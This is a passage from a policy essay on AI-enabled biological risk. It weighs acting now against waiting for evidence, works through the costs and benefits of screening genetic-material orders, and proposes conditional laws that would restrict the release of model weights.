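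The opposing argument is that Anthropic could do this only because it controlled the model and the first known case was survivable. Nobody can ban a user who runs a model from downloaded weights, and the first clear evidence of a working biological attack could be an epidemic. Waiting also relies on a forecast that there will be time to build a defence once the evidence arrives. That is risky, because recent forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too slow than too fast. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code accept that they should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption to identify risks when data are too poor for a complete assessment.

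Both sides can be right about different measures. The biosecurity specialists put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable models, which works out to an average of 300 or 1,500 deaths a year. Suppose better screening of orders for genetic material would prevent one such epidemic in ten, and a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death. Screening would then be worth $300 million a year on the lower estimate and $1.5 billion on the higher.

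If screening costs $100 million a year, it is worthwhile on either estimate, so the government should start now. If it costs $1 billion, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so the government has good reason to pay for laboratory trials that could narrow the gap between them. The share of epidemics prevented is a made-up figure, and both risk estimates could be far too high or too low. But the method still shows which disagreements about the future need settling before anyone acts.

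A legislature can also pass an expensive measure early, with a condition that must be met before it takes effect. For example, a law could restrict the publication of model weights only if two independent laboratories find that beginners with a model's help match trained technicians. Developers would lose nothing until then, and the government wouldn't have to start drafting a law in an emergency. The law would have to name the test and the laboratories in advance, because a developer whose valuable model was close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute both.
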